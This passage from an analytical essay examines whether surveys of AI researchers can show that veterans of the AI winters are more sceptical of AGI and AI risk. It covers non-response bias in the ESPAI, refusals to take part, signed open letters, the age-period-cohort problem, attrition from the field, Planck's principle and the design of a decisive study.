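72 ÷ (72 + 52) ≈ 58%

The seniority gap would disappear if unworried veterans were 1.5 times as likely to reply as worried ones. If worried veterans were instead 1.5 times as likely to reply, the 48 worried veterans would count as 32, making the true share 38% and the gap 20 points. A response bias too small to change the survey's overall message could therefore make its seniority result almost useless, even before allowing for the small number of veterans who replied.

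### The ESPAI team's precautions

Grace and colleagues did more to address non-response than any other team in the table. They first offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied much more often, so they offered everyone the money, including the people in the unpaid group. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was good pay for a student but may have meant less to a senior professor. Larger payments might not help, because AI Impacts had offered $100 the year before and found that, if anything, it lowered the response rate.

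They also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk. This was sensible, because an audience that knows the subject in advance can be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of an ESPAI question to a self-selected audience at Harvard University. The typical answer before the event was a 40–60% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with a median of 5% in the ESPAI. The wording, population and date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

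The ESPAI invitation was not completely neutral. It named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out what the survey was about. In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations in its emails and saw no consistent effect on replies, although it describes this as an informal trial.

In an appendix, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't, using public information about each:

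| Group | How common among those who replied, or how likely to reply |
|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% as common as among those who didn't reply |
| Women | 66% as common as among those who didn't reply |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the people invited overall |
| In Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the people invited overall |

This implies a response rate of about 10% for people with at least 1,000 citations. Their underrepresentation hardly affected the headline results, because those who replied answered much like everyone else.

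This check has two weaknesses as a test of the generational claim. Grace and colleagues looked up when people started their doctorates, which is a better guide than citations to who worked through the AI winters, but they didn't report response rates by start date. More importantly, public records don't show what people think about AI, so the check can show that highly cited researchers replied less often, but not whether those who didn't reply were more sceptical than those who did.

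People with a strong interest in AI risk might have been keener to take part, but AI Impacts also compared opinions and found that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or similar, 5%, as respondents overall. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI risk produced the headline result. The comparison leaves out researchers who had thought about the subject for years, found it foolish and deleted the email. If the generational claim is right, many veterans would be in that group.

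### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who finished his doctorate in 1984 and later became president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because of its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but would have preferred careful research on each risk to a collection of guesses.

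Dietterich's objection is partly about what the answers mean, and a better response rate wouldn't meet it. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 20% chance of ending in disaster if it does, would answer 20% to the question about outcomes. The chance of disaster from HLMI on that view is:

10% × 20% = 2%

If veterans doubt HLMI more than newcomers do, asking respondents to set those doubts aside will make the groups look more alike than they are.

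Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In a later reply to critics, AI Impacts argued that few people left the survey because of the risk questions. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering, after seeing at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction.

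The numbers support this part of the reply. There were 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If every one of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the 38% would fall to:

1,030 ÷ (2,704 + 492) ≈ 32%

That leaves more than 15,000 people who never opened it. Most can't have objected to questions they hadn't seen, but some knew the survey from earlier rounds. Dietterich said the questions had the same slant "as in previous years". Well-known senior researchers are probably more likely than first-year students to remember those rounds and the headlines about them.

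AI Impacts accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they declined, and only 12 did. Two mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research, for example that it would draw attention away from present-day problems. Even if those 12 were typical of non-respondents, which they probably weren't, two out of 12 is consistent with anywhere from about 2% to 48% of non-respondents having this motive.

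Other refusals have little to do with opinion. Mitchell also ignored her invitation, because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects this leaves surveys with more junior people, who have fewer emails to answer. If she is right, the survey would have too few veterans, but those who answered could still be typical of veterans. Not everyone who disliked the questions stayed away. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

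Müller and Bostrom had met the same problem ten years earlier. Their invitation to the most cited authors asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus refused, partly because, he said, talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". This is very close to the argument that the generational claim attributes to veterans, and it helped keep Dreyfus out of the results. Müller and Bostrom later persuaded three non-respondents to answer, too few to show how common his view was among the rest.

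I suspect that refusals like those of Dreyfus and Dietterich lead surveys to undercount scepticism among veterans, because no comparable veteran is on record as refusing out of worry about AI. But published refusals are a poor sample of non-respondents, because people who find a survey alarmist have more reason to explain their refusal in public than people who were too busy.

### Signed statements

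Open letters have many more signatories than most surveys have respondents. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

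The statement has 1,171 signatures but doesn't include the number of employees who could have signed, so we can't calculate the percentage who did. With hypothetical totals, it would be 23% of 5,000 employees but only 6% of 20,000. Even with the right total, the percentage who signed wouldn't measure how many agreed. Unlike a survey, the statement gave people no way to record disagreement, so a missing name could mean disagreement, caution about an employer or an unread email.

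We also can't infer from a signature how likely the person thinks a disaster is. Someone who gives it a 1% chance might sign to keep the option of slowing down as insurance, while someone who gives it 50% might refuse because the request is too weak. Moshe Vardi signed the 2023 pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line of it. We can't use the names to compare generations either, because most are listed with a job title but not the date the person entered the field.

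A long list of signatures is good evidence that some people inside the companies are worried. The ESPAI supports a similar conclusion about published researchers, because about 1,030 of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. This conclusion does not depend on the views of the majority who did not respond.

Signatures could also give a minimum rate of concern about AI risk if someone checked them against a complete list of people. For example, one could look for every living AAAI Fellow among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, then sort the matches by year of election. Fellows who didn't sign would remain unclassified, like the 113 who didn't answer Etzioni's question.

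## Can a winter effect be told apart from age, rank and research area?

If everyone invited to a survey replied and veterans were still more sceptical than newcomers, the AI winters would be one possible reason. But veterans are also older, often hold higher posts and learned different methods as students. A survey team can record rank and training, then compare people who are alike in both. Age is harder to separate from the winters' effect, because the year someone entered the field, together with the year of the survey, determines the length of their career.

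### Career length, survey year and entry year

Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. Age is time since birth, period is the year of measurement, and cohort is the year of birth. Tuberculosis deaths, for example, can fall because fewer people are at a vulnerable age, treatments improve, or later generations grow up healthier. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of articles and found little agreement on how to separate the three.

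For AI researchers, the year of entering the field can replace the year of birth:

career length = survey year − entry year

Suppose that scepticism changes by *a* points with each extra year of career, by *p* points with each later survey year and by *c* points with each later entry year. Now pick any number *k*, add it to *a*, subtract it from *p* and add it to *c*. The prediction for each person changes by:

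*k* × career length − *k* × survey year + *k* × entry year = 0

The new explanation therefore fits the answers exactly as well as the old one, and since *k* can be any number, there are infinitely many such explanations. Here is an example with invented results for people who entered the field in 1986 and 1993:

| Entered the field | Survey year | Career length | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2016 | 30 years | 47% |
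| 1986 | 2023 | 37 years | 40% |
| 1993 | 2016 | 23 years | 40% |
| 1993 | 2023 | 30 years | 33% |

All three of these explanations produce exactly those percentages:

| Explanation | Each extra year of career | Each later survey year | Each later entry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience makes people sceptical | +1 point | −2 points | 0 |
| Early entrants stay more sceptical for life | 0 | −1 point | −1 point |
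| Early entrants are less sceptical, but experience outweighs this | +2 points | −3 points | +1 point |

Only the explanation in the middle row resembles the generational claim, and the one in the bottom row contradicts it. Surveying more people wouldn't help distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same results.

Comparing people with careers of equal length can confuse a winter effect with the effect of events between surveys. The 1986 entrants in 2016 and the 1993 entrants in 2023 had both worked for 30 years, but their answers differ by 14 points. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some or all of the difference could come from events that changed everyone's mind.

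Using only one survey doesn't avoid the problem either. Fosse and Winship point out that the age trend in a single survey is the effect of age minus the effect of cohort. In the example, this is 1 point a year under all three explanations. A panel, which asks the same people the same questions again, mixes the effect of age with the effect of events. The 49 researchers Zhang and colleagues matched across two surveys gave later dates for HLMI the second time, but this could have been due to three more years of experience, three years of AI news or chance.

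Bell (2019), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, concludes that nobody can estimate these straight-line effects without strong assumptions about at least one of them. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible effects. If we assume that experience never makes researchers less sceptical, and that events reduced scepticism by at most 2 points a year, then the effect of each later entry year in the example is between −1 and 0 points. Entering seven years earlier therefore adds between 0 and 7 points of scepticism. These assumptions rule out the bottom row of the table but leave the other two possible.

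### A bend instead of a trend

The straight-line part of each effect is the only part that can't be estimated, because changing *k* tilts the whole line without removing any bumps in it. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* bases its method on this fact.

The generational claim is easier to test because the AI winters were temporary. A winter effect should appear as a break from the trend, with people who entered the field between 1987 and 1993 answering differently from those who entered during the boom of the early 1980s. If doubt simply rose with every year since someone's doctorate, there would be no particular reason to attribute it to the winters.

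Suppose that a survey in 2016 gave these results, again invented:

| Entered the field | Sceptical | After adding 1 point for each year of entry after 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 57% | 57% |
| 1983 | 50% | 57% |
| 1990 | 49% | 63% |
| 1997 | 36% | 57% |

The 1990 entrants are 6 points above the average of the groups on either side of them:

49 − (50 + 36) ÷ 2 = 6

63 − (57 + 57) ÷ 2 = 6

The trend has disappeared from the last column, but the bump is the same size.

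A single survey still couldn't show that the winter caused the bump. In 2016 the 1990 entrants had been working for 26 years, and perhaps people become gloomy at that stage of any career. A second survey in 2023 would help distinguish these explanations. The bump should still appear among the 1990 entrants if the winter caused it, but among the 1997 entrants, who would then have worked for 26 years, if career stage did.

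The expected bend in scepticism by entry year depends on how the AI winters are supposed to have made researchers sceptical. If people's first years in a field affect them most, those who started in 1990 should be the most doubtful. If seeing promises fail is what makes people sceptical, those who started in 1983 should be at least as doubtful, because they joined when the promises were most ambitious. If living through a winter at any age is enough, scepticism should be high among everyone who entered by the early 1990s and lower among those who entered later. People who repeat the generational claim rarely say which of these they mean. An analyst should choose one before looking at the answers, since otherwise almost any bend could be taken as support for the claim.

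The method also assumes that the effects add together without interacting. It would give misleading results if ChatGPT had changed newcomers' minds more than veterans', as we would expect if veterans had learned to distrust impressive demonstrations. Fosse and Winship note that nearly all analyses leave out such interactions, and that each one added to a model makes the identification problem worse.

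### Training, employer and country

A bend could also come from something else that changed around the same time as the winter, most likely how researchers were trained. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1983 probably learned about logic, search and hand-written rules, while someone who finished in 2015 probably learned to train neural networks on data. If people trust the methods they know best, veterans will be more sceptical about today's AI whether or not a winter affected them.

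One could compare people who entered in the same year but learned different methods. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the second winter hit expert systems hardest, so the people with the most old-fashioned training also had the worst winter. Holding training constant in a regression could err in the opposite direction by removing some of the winter effect. Some researchers took up statistical methods because expert systems had failed, so their change of method was part of that effect. It would be sensible to publish the results with and without holding training constant.

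The type of employer probably matters less, at least for views about danger. Academics in the 2025 interviews doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did, so a sample whose veterans mostly worked at universities would exaggerate how sceptical veterans are. But in the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents in universities and in industry gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5%. Their medians for an extremely good outcome were also close, at 10% and 12.75%.

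Country would also tend to exaggerate a gap in timelines, and here we can estimate by how much. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up 39% of those whose region was known. If the share among veterans were only 10% (an invented figure), the difference in region alone would make veterans' forecasts later by about:

(39% − 10%) × 11 years ≈ 3 years

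That is too small to explain a gap of several decades, but it could explain a good part of a gap of five years.

Veterans may seem unworried only because they know the arguments about AI risk less well. But the more senior of Gates's mostly young interviewees seemed to know them better, and if veterans do too, that familiarity would hide some of their scepticism about risk.

Rank, too, could make researchers more or less sceptical. Tenure makes it safer for a professor to hold an unpopular opinion, but that opinion may be that AGI is close in one department and that it is nonsense in another. A professor may also have a large group and many grants that depend on an older approach. But rank is fairly easy to separate from the effect of the winters, because people who finished their doctorates in the same year end up in very different jobs.

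### The people who left

No adjustment can restore people who aren't in the sample. Imagine that 1,000 people entered AI in 1983 and that the winter made 600 of them sceptical. Half of the sceptics then left the field, along with a fifth of the others. The ones who stayed would be 300 sceptics and 320 non-sceptics:

300 ÷ (300 + 320) ≈ 48%

If 48% of newcomers were also sceptical, a survey would find no difference between the generations, even though the winter had made most of the 1983 entrants sceptical. The survey would miss people like Robin Hanson, who left AI in 1993.

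Departures could also create a gap without anyone changing their views. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 were cautious from the start and 600 were enthusiasts. When funding ran out, half of the enthusiasts left for more exciting work, but only a fifth of the cautious researchers left. That leaves 320 cautious researchers out of 620, or 52%, up from 40%. A survey would find this generation more sceptical, and readers could wrongly attribute the change to the experience of losing funding.

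I think it is at least as plausible that enthusiasts left the field during a winter as that sceptics did, since a boom attracts people who want to be part of one. Nobody seems to have counted either group.

Selection also happens when people enter the field. A student who chose AI in 1990, when its reputation was poor, may have been a true believer or content with modest technical problems. A student who chose it in 1983 may have been drawn by the money. These groups could have held different opinions before they started work, which would produce a bend just where the generational claim predicts one. Even a clear bend would therefore show only that the winters affected who was in the field or what they thought, without showing which.

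### Age and new ideas in science

People often confuse the generational claim with a more general belief that old scientists resist new ideas. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, veterans would doubt AGI even if AI had never had a winter.

The historical evidence is mostly against Planck. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested his idea in 1978 on British scientists' reactions to Darwin. According to Hektoen International, they traced the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted evolution. Those who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. This small minority may be why Planck's remark sounds true, since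 the last opponents of an idea tend to be old even when most old people have accepted it.

Older geologists were quicker to accept plate tectonics. Among 96 North American earth scientists, those who had adopted the idea of moving continents by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Most geologists still thought the idea absurd then, and a young scientist who supported it took a serious professional risk. After strong evidence appeared in 1966, the age gap narrowed and then reversed.

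Something similar could have happened with AI risk. When colleagues treated the subject as slightly disreputable, senior researchers with secure jobs could discuss it more safely than doctoral students. As it became respectable, younger people may have caught up and overtaken them. The difference between generations would then depend on the year of the survey, so 2016 and 2023 surveys could give different results.

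Research reported in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education gives Planck some support. It concluded that younger scientists are "more tolerant of novelty in their work", but this was about trying new ideas in their own research. A 65-year-old can keep writing papers about logic and still believe that neural networks will reach AGI by 2035.

The best-known recent test, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happens to a subject when its leading scientist dies. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared the 3,076 narrow subfields they had worked in with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The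 newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and drew on more recent work.

This fits Planck's remark less well than the title suggests. The people who moved in were mostly outsiders to the subfield, but not necessarily young. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively early, and the effect was small and uncertain for older ones. If ageing scientists were the obstacle, the deaths of the oldest should have made the most difference. The stars also don't seem to have blocked anyone deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US federal health research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous name.

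"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" counted papers and grants, not beliefs, and warns against applying its results to other sciences. A few admired sceptics could in principle have kept a whole AI subfield cautious, including its youngest members. A survey that compared age groups would then miss their influence.

All these studies also concern ideas that turned out well or at least led to good papers. Unlike an opponent of Darwin in 1859, a researcher who doubted in 1970 that machines would soon match people was right, so we shouldn't treat every doubt about AGI as an old scientist's failure to keep up.

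### A study that could decide the matter

The most useful change would be to sample researchers by year of doctorate instead of by recent publications. Universities' thesis records would list people who finished AI doctorates in, say, 1980–86, 1987–93 and 1994–2000, including those who later went into banking or retired. Comparing those who stayed with those who left would show which departures the winters caused.

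We can work out roughly how many replies this would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bend of 10 percentage points, using the usual 5% significance level, each of the three groups needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 294 people

The 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no answer, and the 1.5 comes from comparing one group with the average of two others. At the ESPAI's 15% response rate, the team would have to invite about 1,960 people per group, and there may not have been that many AI doctorates in those years. At the 41% rate Etzioni got from the AAAI Fellows, about 720 would be enough. Detecting a bend of 5 points would require four times as many people.

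Everyone would have to answer identical questions, with separate questions on whether AGI is possible, when it will come and how dangerous it is. The team would then survey the same people every few years, adding new entrants each time, to see whether a departure from the trend stayed with the people who entered the field during the winter or appeared in whoever had reached the same career stage. Keeping people in the panel would be hard. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the 2016 respondents, people with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied but 29% of those who didn't. Since AGI timelines differ by region, uneven losses like this can look like a change of opinion.

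The survey should also ask whether each person lost a grant or a job, or had to drop a research topic, during a winter. Entry year is only an indirect measure of experiencing a winter, and a poor one if Haigh is right that most researchers didn't notice the first. Fosse and Winship recommend measuring the suspected causes directly where possible. The survey team should also check the answers against funding records, since people's present opinions may have changed how they remember the 1980s.

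These records would allow the most convincing comparison, between people who finished their doctorates in the same year but whose laboratories either lost or kept their funding. Both groups would have the same career length, entry year and survey year, so the age-period-cohort problem wouldn't arise. If those whose laboratories lost funding were no more sceptical than the others, it would be hard to attribute their scepticism to the loss. If they were more sceptical, that would support a winter effect, though the laboratories that suffered most in the 1970s were elite ones, and their members may have differed from other researchers to begin with.

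Comparisons between countries work in a similar way. The first winter hit Britain's universities hard, while the American AI community as a whole kept growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of the British researchers who entered just before 1973 are sceptical, compared with 45% of those who entered in the early 1980s, and that the American figures are 50% and 47%. The extra British gap is:

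(55 − 45) − (50 − 47) = 7 points

Ageing and recent news should have affected both countries about equally, so the subtraction removes their effects. A team could do the same for the second winter by comparing the United States with countries where funding stayed steady after 1987 or fell later.

It is probably too late to isolate the effect of the first winter well, because someone who finished a doctorate at 28 in 1972 is now 82. Those who finished at the same age between 1986 and 1990, around the second winter, are now 64 to 68, so many of them are still working or easy to find.
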